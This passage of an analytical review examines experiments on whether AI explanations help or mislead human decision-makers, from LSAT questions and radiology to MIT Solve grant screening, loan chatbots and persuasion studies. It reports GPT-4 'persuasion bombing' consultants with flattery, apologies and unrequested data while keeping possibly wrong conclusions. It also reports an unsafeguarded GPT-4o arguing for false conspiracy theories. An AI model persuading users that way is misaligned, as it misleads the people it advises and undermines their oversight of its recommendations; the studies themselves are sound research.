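Xu and colleagues favour expertise as the explanation. In Zewe's article, Xu describes a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind and tests the AI's reasons against their training, while a lay person uses those reasons to form an initial opinion. This is plausible and consistent with the physicians' better-placed confidence.

But expertise didn't reliably protect professionals from wrong advice. Experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong diagnoses that headed a list of five. Both general radiologists and specialists working on cases in their own field did better with step-by-step explanations than with a differential diagnosis, and the benefit didn't depend much on specialisation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with plain AI support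 and 82.7 per cent with explanations, giving equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions. The gain was real but modest, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations. The students who gained so much on the LSAT questions were not experts in law or logic. It is harder to establish whether expertise protects people who screen funding proposals, because there is often no agreed answer.

The LSAT students had everything they needed to check the explanation. The argument was on the screen, in the same language as the reasons, and they could reread it to see whether an answer choice followed. Someone looking at a mole could check that it was lopsided but not whether this mattered. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate sentences back into shapes, which Cohen and colleagues suggest may have used up the attention they needed for checking.

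Being able to check an explanation doesn't help people who don't check it. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants accepted the answer about Brazil or another self-contradictory answer, and most never opened a source. One difference is that the LSAT students earned more for each correct answer, while Kim and colleagues paid a flat fee. Pay can't fully explain the different results, because the students who did the visual puzzles had the same incentive and gained little from explanations.

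The explanations also differed in whether they discussed the correct answer when the AI was wrong. ChatGPT-5's comments on the LSAT questions always did, because they covered all four choices. The explanations of moles gave reasons for only one diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses shown to radiologists falls between these cases, and it shows that mentioning alternatives doesn't always help. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in four of those the right diagnosis was missing from the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list gives doctors a false impression of completeness, so they stop looking for other possibilities. GPT-4 also ranked the diagnoses and gave reasons for dismissing the lower ones, which would have steered readers away from the right answer even in the three cases where the list included it.

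Of the three candidates, checkable reasons fit the results best, provided that readers have a motive to check them and the reasons cover the right answer as well as the AI's. But this conclusion rests on comparing experiments with different participants, AI models, tasks and prompts. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even their two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. A direct test would give one group of LSAT students ChatGPT-5's comments on all four choices and another group only its comment on the answer it recommends. If recovery from wrong advice fell back towards 27.5 per cent in the second group, the benefit would have come from the comments on the other choices.

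## Ambiguous criteria, matters of taste and time pressure

People also use AI recommendations for decisions that have no verifiably correct answer, such as whether a funding proposal is promising or which of two products to buy. The experiment at MIT Solve tested narrative explanations on real funding applications, using both factual and subjective criteria.

### The MIT Solve experiment

MIT Solve received more than 2,200 applications to its 2024 challenges. Staff normally screen out about half before outside reviewers score the rest. Applications must meet five criteria. Staff consider three objective: the product has reached at least the prototype stage, addresses the challenge and depends on technology. They consider the other two subjective: the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and it is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time.

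Lane and colleagues recruited 228 people to screen 48 applications, which they drew at random from the 531 submitted to a health challenge. They counted 72 of the screeners as experts because they worked for MIT Solve, reviewed for it or had another affiliation with it. The other 156 were business undergraduates or members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates. The researchers randomly assigned each person to two of three conditions, with 5 to 15 applications in each:

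- With no AI recommendation, screeners saw the full application and the criteria.
- With a bare recommendation, they also saw whether GPT-4 would pass or fail the application on each criterion.
- With a narrative, they saw the same verdicts and about 200 words of reasons for each one.

All screeners could also open an AI-written summary of the application, so even the first condition involved some AI help.

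The screeners made 3,002 decisions. Without recommendations, they passed 68 per cent of applications, whereas GPT-4 recommended passing only 20 of the 48 (42 per cent). The researchers had deliberately made GPT-4 strict by instructing it to pass only applications that clearly met the criterion. They chose the 75 per cent cutoff for its probabilities because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications, but they describe that cutoff as somewhat arbitrary.

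### Which decisions the narratives changed

The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendation. In the first column, they had not seen it.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI recommendation | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (20 applications) | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on an objective criterion (11) | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
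| Fail on a subjective criterion (17) | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

Narratives made a clear difference only when GPT-4 rejected an application on subjective grounds. Screeners accepted those rejections 11.5 points more often with narratives than with the bare recommendation (p = .006), a difference Lane and colleagues round to 12. Screeners accepted objective rejections 3.3 points less often with narratives, a difference well within chance. Over all 48 applications, screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's 73 per cent of the time with bare recommendations and 75 per cent with narratives. The finding that narratives increase compliance therefore comes almost entirely from the 17 applications GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds.

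Expertise did not visibly reduce the effect of narratives on subjective rejections. Narratives raised acceptance of these rejections by about 14 points among experts and 11 among non-experts, and the difference could easily be chance. However, the experts had experience with MIT Solve, not necessarily with health care. The groups did differ when GPT-4 recommended a pass. With narratives, non-experts passed these applications 16 points more often than without AI, compared with only 3 points for experts.

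The contrast between objective and subjective criteria is less certain than it looks. When GPT-4 gave a bare rejection on subjective grounds, 56 per cent of decisions went against it, and narratives reduced that share by about a fifth. Only 18 per cent of decisions went against its bare rejections on objective grounds. Reducing that share by a fifth would have raised acceptance by less than 4 points, an effect the experiment was too small to rule out. The same applies to recommendations to pass, where there was even less disagreement for narratives to reduce.

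The narratives may also have contained more information about the subjective criteria. Screeners with bare recommendations could see which criterion an application had failed. If it was "prototype stage", they could check the applicant's answer about the product's stage of development, but if it was quality, they did not know which answer to check. A narrative pointing out that the application never explains how patients would get the product gives them something specific to check. A 12-point effect on subjective criteria and none on objective ones is therefore what we would expect whether narratives inform people or persuade them.

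Interviews with MIT Solve staff suggest another reason. Screeners often gave applicants the benefit of the doubt when they could find no clear reason to reject them, and a narrative provides one. Screeners also had to record which criterion an application had failed, and a bare "fail" on quality left them to justify the choice themselves. The experiment had no placebo explanation as a control, so it cannot show whether a reason changes the decision because it is sound or because it makes rejection easier to defend.

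Lane and colleagues used mouse clicks to measure how closely people examined the applications. They report that with narratives, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override GPT-4's objective rejections, but their regression coefficients do not support this. Screeners who clicked 2.7 times as much were about 39 points less likely to pass these applications without AI recommendations, and about 11 points less likely with narratives. Narratives therefore came with a weaker link, but screeners who clicked more still overrode fewer rejections. Clicks are also a doubtful measure of scrutiny here, because screeners had to click to select the failed criterion when they rejected an application.

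### Whether the decisions improved

To find out whether AI help led to better choices, the researchers asked MIT Solve judges to each rate six randomly chosen applications. They then compared the average rating of applications that screeners passed with that of applications they failed. A larger gap means the screeners' choices agreed more with the judges' ratings.

| What the judges rated | No AI recommendation | Bare recommendation | Recommendation with narrative |
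|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of AI help widened the gap. Lane and colleagues (2024) conclude that screeners given bare recommendations also did better than those given narratives, but the evidence for this is weak. The two groups differ by at most 0.07, with a margin of error of about 0.1, and the narrative group did slightly better on feasibility. The true margin of error is probably wider, because the analysis treats 3,002 decisions as independent when the judges rated only 48 applications.

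The next version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious on this point. It reports that both AI conditions outperformed screening without AI, but that narratives increased compliance over bare recommendations without improving quality. It attributes the compliance partly to the narratives' coherence, and adds that narratives may have led screeners to reject more unconventional applications with high potential.

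Press accounts of the 2026 version describe a worse result for narratives. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as saying that recommendations alone improved decisions and narratives did not. With narratives, screeners followed more of GPT-4's rejections, including rejections of applications that an expert panel would have advanced. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the researchers' term for correctly overruling the AI. Wright calls all 228 screeners experienced evaluators, although most were students or recent graduates.

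The conclusion about narratives has changed from "better than no AI" to "no improvement", although the size of the experiment has not changed. The reason may be a new standard of quality. The 2024 analysis used average ratings, which can show whether screeners preferred the stronger applications but not whether a particular rejection was a mistake. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* (2026), by the technology firm Okoone, reports that the later analysis compared each decision with the verdict of four experts, so wrong rejections can be counted. Neither article gives the number of wrong rejections or directly compares the two AI groups. That comparison matters because bare recommendations could show a significant improvement and narratives a non-significant one even if the two groups hardly differed.

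Narratives can increase rejections without improving decisions. Suppose the experts would reject a share q of the 17 applications that GPT-4 failed on subjective grounds. Narratives produced 11.5 extra rejections per 100 decisions on these applications. If the extra rejections were spread evenly across them, 11.5 × q would be right and 11.5 × (1 − q) would be wrong. If q were 0.5, accuracy would not change. If q were 0.6, about 7 of the extra rejections would be right and 4.6 wrong, so accuracy would rise slightly even though more good applications failed.

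The two kinds of mistake also have different costs. Passing a weak application wastes some of a reviewer's time, but rejecting a strong one may end its chances. If a wrong rejection does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the extra rejections are worthwhile only when

q / (1 − q) > k

With k at 3, the experts would have to agree with more than 75 per cent of GPT-4's subjective rejections. On the other hand, MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications, but its screeners rejected only 32 per cent without AI recommendations, 38 per cent with bare recommendations and 43 per cent with narratives. By that standard, the narratives corrected some of the screeners' excessive leniency, even if they also led screeners to reject some good applications.

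MIT Solve usually limits the damage one screener can do by having two people judge each application separately and meet if they disagree. But if both see the same recommendation, they are more likely to make the same mistake. The acceptance rates above suggest roughly how often two screeners would both reject an application that GPT-4 failed on subjective grounds, without discussing it. If the two decide independently and all such applications are equally likely to be rejected, this would happen 6 per cent of the time without a recommendation (0.237²), 19 per cent with a bare recommendation and 31 per cent with a narrative. Since some applications are more likely to be rejected than others, the real figures would be somewhat higher.

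Okoone reports that the researchers link the effect on rejections to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Rejecting an idea also avoids committing money to it and is easier to justify when its prospects are uncertain. This is plausible, but the experiment tested it poorly. Screeners already agreed with most of GPT-4's recommendations to pass and disagreed with most of its subjective rejections, so narratives could change far more minds about the rejections. A fairer test would use applications on which unaided screeners are evenly divided, and give some screeners a narrative for passing each one and others a narrative for failing it.

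### An expert panel as the standard

The panel's verdicts are opinions about which applications deserve to advance, and they don't record which products later reached patients. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a paper on how people select ideas, notes that organisations widely treat panels as the gold standard for judging early-stage ideas, although screening failures are invisible. Rejected projects rarely get a chance to succeed, so there is seldom evidence that the panel was wrong to reject them.

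Panel errors can hide real differences between groups of screeners. Suppose a group makes the right decision in a share a of cases, and the panel is wrong in a share e of cases, unrelated to the group's own errors. The group agrees with the panel when both are right or both are wrong, so

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If the panel is wrong 15 per cent of the time, a 10-point improvement in the quality of decisions would appear as only 7 points. Finding no improvement is therefore weaker evidence that decisions did not improve than it would be with a reliable answer key. A panel of four experts can also tie. If each expert independently had a 75 per cent chance of judging an application correctly, the panel would tie on about a fifth of applications, and the result would depend on how the researchers broke those ties.

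Shared biases are harder to deal with, because a panel with the same biases would confirm mistakes. *Innovating with Generative AI* cites research by Mueller and colleagues in which people associated novelty with impracticality even when they said they valued creativity. If the experts, the screeners and GPT-4 all undervalue unusual ideas, the panel will count the rejection of a good unusual application as correct. It would then undercount wrong rejections among the applications that Lane and colleagues worry about.

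MIT Solve could learn more by advancing a small random sample of the applications that screeners reject, without telling later reviewers which ones they are. If those applications won prizes or raised money nearly as often as the others, the screening would be discarding good ideas. The test would be imperfect, since winning a prize helps a project succeed.

MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* says the research showed that AI help brought decisions closer to expert evaluations, most of all for novices, but it warns that persuasive reasons may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas. In *AI in the Driver's Seat?*, an interview published by the Foster School of Business, Boussioux is similarly positive, saying that non-experts with AI help can evaluate proposals as effectively as experts. Both statements are about AI help in general, and neither shows that adding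 the narratives helped.

### Rapid screening and time pressure

Every screener saw a two-and-a-half-minute countdown for each application. The abstract of a 2025 working-paper version, which the blog Ethical Psychology (2025) reproduces, describes the narratives as increasing reliance "under the high cognitive load of rapid innovation screening". But no group worked without the countdown or with a longer one, so the results can't show whether narratives would have had less effect on people with more time.

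The narratives were long for such a short task. At 250 words a minute, reading 200 words on each of five criteria would take four minutes, not counting the application itself. Yet screeners took about as long with narratives as without AI (2 seconds less, with a margin of error of about 8). If they spent time reading GPT-4's reasons, they must have spent less on something else, most likely reading the application. They may also have skimmed the narratives or read only the one for the failed criterion. The researchers recorded how long most participants spent on different parts of the screen, but the 2024 paper analyses clicks and total time, which can't distinguish these possibilities.

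*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) observed this kind of shift in attention directly, using eye tracking. People planning nurses' shifts received AI advice with or without explanations. With explanations, they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide about. The researchers conclude that the explanations replaced independent checking. Even so, people did not accept significantly more of the advice and were not significantly more confident in their decisions, although several linked explanations to greater trust and willingness to act in interviews. The researchers suspect that their explanations were not prominent or concise enough to affect decisions.

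Time pressure could increase or reduce the narrative's influence. A screener in a hurry has less time to compare the narrative with the application, and may rely on the narrative alone. But the screener also has less time to read the narrative, and may look only at the AI's recommendation. Which of these happens probably depends on how long the narrative is and how long it takes to check. A single sentence with a page reference might help more under time pressure, because the screener wouldn't have to search the whole application.

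Screeners spent about 25 seconds less on each application in their second condition than in their first, and the order of the conditions was random. The researchers could therefore check whether narratives raised acceptance more in the second condition. That result would fit the idea that narratives matter more when people decide quickly, but it would be weak evidence, because by then the screeners had also become more practised, more tired and more familiar with GPT-4's verdicts.

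A proper test would assign people at random to a short or a generous time limit, and within each group to bare recommendations or narratives. It would then compare the effect of the narrative in the two groups:

(acceptance with narrative − acceptance without, short limit) − (acceptance with narrative − acceptance without, generous limit)

Finding that hurried people accept more recommendations would not answer the question, because they might do so with or without a narrative. The comparison has to include many decisions on wrong recommendations, because chance affects all four acceptance rates. Suppose these rates are around 60 per cent and the narrative's effect is 10 percentage points larger with the short limit. Detecting this difference with 80 per cent probability would take about 750 independent decisions on wrong recommendations in each of the four groups, or 3,000 in total. The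 MIT Solve experiment collected that many on right and wrong recommendations together.

Such a test would be useful because organisations often introduce AI to save time. Innovation Growth Lab's database entry for the MIT Solve trial lists time efficiency among the outcomes, but AI recommendations did not make the screeners faster. Boussioux attributes this to experts looking for evidence to confirm or challenge GPT-4's suggestions, although a fixed countdown may also have hidden any savings. MIT Solve later adopted an AI screening tool and reports that it halved screening time in 2025. The organisation estimates that screening its 2,900 applications without the tool would have taken more than 190 hours, or about four minutes each. If staff now spend half as long on each application, they have less time to check the AI's reasons, but the tool may instead save time by sparing them some applications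 altogether.

### Matters of taste

A screener judges on behalf of an organisation, which can set a standard and overrule the decision, whereas someone choosing a film or a bottle of shampoo can use their own standard. An explanation can still mislead this person about the product, which comparing their ratings from before and after trying it can reveal. An explanation can also change their choice without creating any false belief, by drawing attention to a quality they would otherwise have given little weight.

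*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested four kinds of language-model explanations for products that differed in sustainability. One framed sustainability as a benefit, and another described what other people do (a descriptive social norm). A third took sustainability into account but used neither device, and a fourth dealt only with the shopper's preferences. The benefit and social-norm explanations moved choices towards the more sustainable product, while shoppers who saw the other two chose it no more often than chance.

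The researchers also checked whether people were simply responding to longer texts. Among the three versions that dealt with sustainability, a difference in length between the two products' explanations did not predict which product people chose (estimated odds ratio 1.24, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.84). A considerable effect is still possible, since an odds ratio of 1.84 would raise a 50 per cent share to 65 per cent. However, the estimated effects of the benefit and social-norm versions were larger still. The fourth version was also longer than the third, at 34 words against 29 on average, and neither changed which product people chose. Length alone therefore can't account for the results. The researchers did not adjust their main results for length because the extra words were part of the explanations they were testing, as with the radiologists' step-by-step explanations.

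These results show that presentation can steer a choice, but not that it did so beyond the information in the text. A description of a benefit may tell shoppers something they didn't know. A statement about other shoppers is also informative if it is true and those shoppers have similar needs. Nunes and Jannach found conflicting results on whether explanations persuade people. The positive results came mainly from explanations based on social information, such as other people's ratings, while explanations based on tags had negative results. High ratings from many viewers are some evidence that a film is good. The greener detergent's popularity with most shoppers is weaker evidence that it will clean a particular shopper's clothes, although that popularity may matter to someone who wants to do their share.

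Matters of taste have no right answer, so an effect beyond informational content can be defined here as a change in choice that comes from the wording when the shopper has the same facts either way. To test for one, researchers could show every shopper all the true and relevant facts about two detergents. Half of the shoppers would also read a warm description of detergent A and a plain one of B, and the other half the reverse. If 65 per cent choose A when A has the warm description and 40 per cent choose it when B does, the choices of at least 25 per cent of shoppers depend on which product got the warmer wording. Those shoppers need not have made a mistake, and some may have been indifferent between the two.

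Whether that influence is objectionable depends partly on how much the choice matters to the person. If two detergents suit a shopper equally well, a nudge towards one of them leaves the shopper no worse off. If the favoured product is more expensive or works less well, the shopper gives up money or quality for a reason that may not be their own. Researchers could measure this by asking people beforehand how much extra they would pay for a more sustainable product, then checking whether the explanation leads them to pay more than they said. A higher payment would not prove manipulation, because some people will have changed their minds for good reasons.

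Asking people later whether they liked the product helps less here than with films. A shopper can tell whether a detergent cleans well but not whether it reduced pollution, and the benefit of reduced pollution goes mostly to other people. A better check would be to tell shoppers afterwards that the text was designed to favour the sustainable product, show them a plain list of facts about both products, and let them exchange their purchase for free. Some shoppers may keep the product just to avoid the bother of exchanging it, so a comparison group that read plain descriptions from the start should get the same offer.

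## Explanations given in conversation

The screeners at MIT Solve could read GPT-4's reasons but couldn't ask about them. If a chatbot told a screener that an application names no partner clinic, the screener could ask what the application says about partners, or object that page two mentions one. In a conversation, unlike a single text, the user can choose the questions, and the system can answer objections, take a friendly tone and fit its answers to the person.

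Users can learn more when they choose the questions, because they know which points they are unsure about. A screener who has already noticed the vague product description can ask about funding instead, while a fixed paragraph would cover both. But users can only ask about problems they think of, and they may stop at the first answer that satisfies them.

An answer to an objection is informative if the system responds differently when its recommendation is wrong. Suppose a system is right 80 per cent of the time and, when a user objects, withdraws 5 per cent of its right recommendations and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the user should be 84 per cent sure that a recommendation is right if the system maintains it, and 40 per cent sure if the system withdraws it. If the system defends right and wrong recommendations equally often and equally well, the user should still be 80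 per cent sure after hearing the defence, unless it contains something they can check.

A friendly tone makes people more likely to accept a recommendation, but it doesn't help them judge whether the recommendation is right unless the system is friendlier when it is right. Tailoring an explanation to the person can inform them, persuade them, or both. For example, a screener who studied business can check the system's reasons more easily if it explains a medical term. If the system instead selects the reasons most likely to win that screener over, the screener will find them harder to reject.

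### A dashboard, a menu and a chatbot

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared several ways of giving people the same explanations ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Their 306 participants each judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, based on 11 facts such as income and credit history. For each applicant, they made a decision, saw an AI system's verdict and decided again. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. There were five groups of 61 or 62 people:

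- The control group saw only the AI's verdict.
- The dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation in separate tabs. These included SHAP scores, the smallest change to the application that would reverse the verdict, and a tool for editing the application to see what the AI would then predict.
- The menu group got the same five explanations from a simple chatbot, by clicking on ready-made questions.
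- The steered group used a similar chatbot that also directed them to the facts they had named as most important to their own first decision.
- The language-model group typed questions to GPT-4, which chose among the five explanations and put the results into prose.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* gives each group's average accuracy and how often its final decisions agreed with the AI. With only two possible answers, these figures determine how often people accepted right advice (H) and wrong advice (F):

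accuracy = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × (1 − F)

agreement = 0.7 × H + 0.3 × F

The table shows the results, along with relative AI reliance (wrong first answers that people changed to the AI's correct ones) and relative self-reliance (correct first answers that people kept when the AI was wrong).

| Group | Accuracy | Right advice accepted (H) | Wrong advice accepted (F) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
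|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 76% | 70% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 85% | 50% | 29% |
| Menu | 67% | 90% | 87% | 60% | 23% |
| Steered | 64% | 85% | 85% | 52% | 26% |
| Language model | 63% | 87% | 93% | 48% | 11% |

Every kind of explanation made people more willing to accept advice, but none significantly improved their accuracy. Discrimination (d') was between 0 and 0.2 in the first four groups. It was about −0.4 in the language model group, meaning that people in this group accepted wrong advice more often than right advice. Their relative self-reliance was also significantly lower than in the dashboard group.

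The dashboard and the menu offered the same explanations and let people choose what to look at, so comparing them shows what turn-taking adds. It seems to have added little, since the menu group accepted 4 percentage points more of the right advice and 2 points more of the wrong advice than the dashboard group. But each group made only about 183 decisions on wrong advice, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about 10 points.

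People using the language model could ask anything, got answers in fluent prose and took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for those using the dashboard. Their higher acceptance of wrong advice is a warning about such chatbots, but the experiment can't show which of these differences caused it. He and colleagues also added this group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan.

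Understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the conversational interface and the dashboard, although according to the abstract both were higher with the conversational interface. Compared with the control group, people with the dashboard or either of the simple chatbots found the AI more understandable and predictable, but did not rate it as significantly more reliable or say that they trusted it more.

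He et al. suggest that people relied on the AI too much because the explanations gave them an illusion of understanding it. Their data provide only limited support for this. People who reported more understanding and trust tended to rely on the AI too much, but they may have been more trusting to begin with. Showing that people overestimated their understanding would require comparing how much they thought they understood with how much they actually did.

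The objective measure of understanding was a poor basis for that comparison. Participants named the three facts that most influenced their own decision, and the researchers scored how well these matched the AI's most important inputs, as ranked by SHAP. The language-model group scored significantly lower than the other groups that received explanations. But someone can know what the AI considers important and still decide on other grounds, or follow its verdict without adopting its criteria. The language-model group also tended to trust the AI slightly less than those groups did, although not significantly. If an inflated impression of the AI had caused their extra reliance on wrong advice, they should have trusted it more.

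### Defending an answer under questioning

Researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied how GPT-4 replies to objections. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that they logged 4,339 prompts from 72 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Many asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions.

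The researchers call what followed "persuasion bombing". GPT-4 first added statistics that supported its original conclusion. If consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the conclusion. When they questioned it again, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly "we" language. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that GPT-4 sent users large volumes of data and analysis they hadn't requested.

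Logs like these are good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, and they show that asking a model to check its own answer may produce a longer defence of it. They are weaker evidence that the questions caused the persuasion, because the consultants may have pressed hardest on the weakest answers, or GPT-4's replies may have become longer and more apologetic in any long conversation. Researchers could test this by restarting copies of the logged conversations just before each objection, sending an objection in some and a neutral request in others, and comparing the replies.

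The researchers also can't tell from the logs how much the persuasion changed the consultants' decisions. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that people are persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output. To measure that effect, the researchers would need a comparison group who got a plain answer or an admission of doubt when they objected.

Some of what the researchers classed as persuasion is also what a careful user would want. Their categories include data comparisons, visible calculations and structured reasoning, which are reasonable responses to a request for justification. A model defending a right answer would produce them too. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions "even when they were wrong", but doesn't give the key figures, which are how often it withdrew right answers and how often it withdrew wrong ones. Stephen Downes, who writes about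 online learning, doubts that the task had a correct answer and points out that the model dates from 2023.

The 72 consultants may not be typical either. The study included 244 consultants, according to *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026). If the 72 were those who tried to check GPT-4's output, they were probably more sceptical than the rest, or had received worse answers. The study gives good reason to test how models respond to objections, but it doesn't justify the conclusion that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised", as Hila Lifshitz, another of the researchers, claims.

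### Warmth and tailoring

Controlled experiments can vary the social side of a conversation while keeping the arguments the same. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) did this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 and answered both questions again.

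The assistant always used the same prewritten arguments that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It was warm with half of the participants, using greetings, praise and emojis. Independently of warmth, it tailored the conversation for half of all participants by mentioning their work, studies or hobbies and explaining the arguments with analogies from them.

The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone made the reduction about 7 points smaller, and so did tailoring alone. With both warmth and tailoring, the reduction was 3.6 points smaller than with the neutral, untailored assistant, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .285).

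These results count against the idea that friendliness or personal references reliably make an assistant more persuasive, but they are weaker evidence that either one backfires. Both effects were barely significant (p = .031 and .033) and smaller than the smallest effect the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, so the estimates may well be too large. Tailoring also made the answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither effect was significant on its own, although the combination of the two still made a significant difference.

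Decisions did not differ detectably between the four versions. In each, 54 to 60 per cent of the people who had approved the budget now rejected it, whereas only 9.5 per cent of those who had rejected it now approved it. Some people might have changed their minds just because they had to decide again, and there was no group without the assistant to show how many would have done so. But random changes would be unlikely to go so heavily in one direction, so the arguments probably had a large effect in all four versions. The assistant also ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget.

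The scenario had no correct answer, and both sides offered opinions instead of facts, so the experiment can't show whether people were too accepting. Participants may have been easier to persuade than a loan officer or doctor would be, because they had no personal stake in the decision and no prior knowledge of the project.

Other experiments have found that tailoring makes a model more persuasive, but the effect may be small. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4, which sometimes received information about its opponent's background. In debates where GPT-4 had this information and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 per cent of the time. That figure compares tailored GPT-4 with humans, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 had without the information.

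A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), isolated the effect of tailoring. In it, 76,977 people in the United Kingdom discussed political issues with language models that tried to persuade them. Giving the models information about the person, or training them to use it, raised persuasion by an average of 0.43 points on a 100-point scale. No method of tailoring raised it by more than 1 point.

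### When the assistant asks the questions

An assistant can also tailor its answers by asking what the user wants, which can improve the recommendation itself. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, an assistant asked half of its users two questions before recommending earbuds or a flat. The questions reduced the share of answers that people wanted to change because of a personal preference from 19 to 11 per cent.

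The questions also made people more willing to accept wrong answers. Each task set firm requirements, and two of the three answers each person saw broke one of them. With the questions, people accepted 76 per cent of the correct answers unchanged, up from 61 per cent without them, and 52 per cent of the answers that broke a requirement, up from 39 per cent. As a result, d' rose only from 0.56 to 0.66, well within its margin of error of about 0.5, while c fell from 0 to −0.38, a change larger than its margin of about 0.2.

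One task shows how this could happen. The user needs a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves. The user says yes, and the assistant recommends a self-install lock that will take two weeks to arrive. The recommendation matches the user's preference but misses the deadline, which is still on the screen.

People who had answered questions accepted 60 per cent of the assistant's answers that had a mistake in a part of the task it had asked about, and 43 per cent of those with a mistake in the part it had not asked about. They also pointed out the mistake less often in the first case (23 against 37 per cent). Zheng and colleagues suggest that discussing a part of the task made it feel settled. However, the parts of the answer that had been discussed also matched the person's preferences, while the remaining part followed a preference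 that the researchers had picked at random. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of a better-fitting answer.

To test the exchange more fairly, researchers could have all participants give their preferences on a form first. The assistant would then ask half of them the same questions again, and everyone would receive answers that fit their preferences equally well. If the participants who were asked again accepted more answers that broke a requirement, the exchange would be the cause.

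### Facts and manner in persuasive dialogue

The clearest evidence on whether a conversation persuades people through its facts or its manner comes from attempts to change their opinions. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that the moon landings were faked. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100, before and after a language model argued against it. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

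| Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Full conversation | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI instructed to be brief | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
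| **Second experiment** | |
| Full conversation | 14.6 |
| One message fitted to the person's belief | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the facts and reasoned arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The AI that tried only to inform built much less rapport than the one in the full conversation, but changed beliefs about as much. A single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the full conversation's effect (interval 58 to 101 per cent). Most of the effect therefore didn't depend on people asking questions or getting answers to their objections, although these may have added something.

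The experiments could reliably detect only large differences. The informing version could have been up to 3.7 points less effective than the full conversation, about a third of the effect, so rapport may still make a smaller contribution. The version without facts also differed in other ways. In 91 per cent of its opening messages, the AI asked people to consider those affected by the events, such as the victims of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it told more stories. If these appeals annoyed people, they caused part of the lost effect, and the missing facts did not account for all of it.

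Claims presented as facts can persuade people even when they are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it, with the side chosen at random. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they contained more new information than the arguments against them.

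A fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so people moved about as far towards wrong conclusions as towards right ones. The largest shifts gave some sign that people could tell right conclusions from wrong ones, since 16 per cent moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it.

After the researchers told the standard version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a theory, but raised it by only 4.6 points when arguing for one, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The share of clearly false claims among those it made in favour of the theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent. The instruction therefore made the model's persuasiveness a better guide to whether it was right. The samples were recruited separately, so other differences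 between them may also have contributed to these results.

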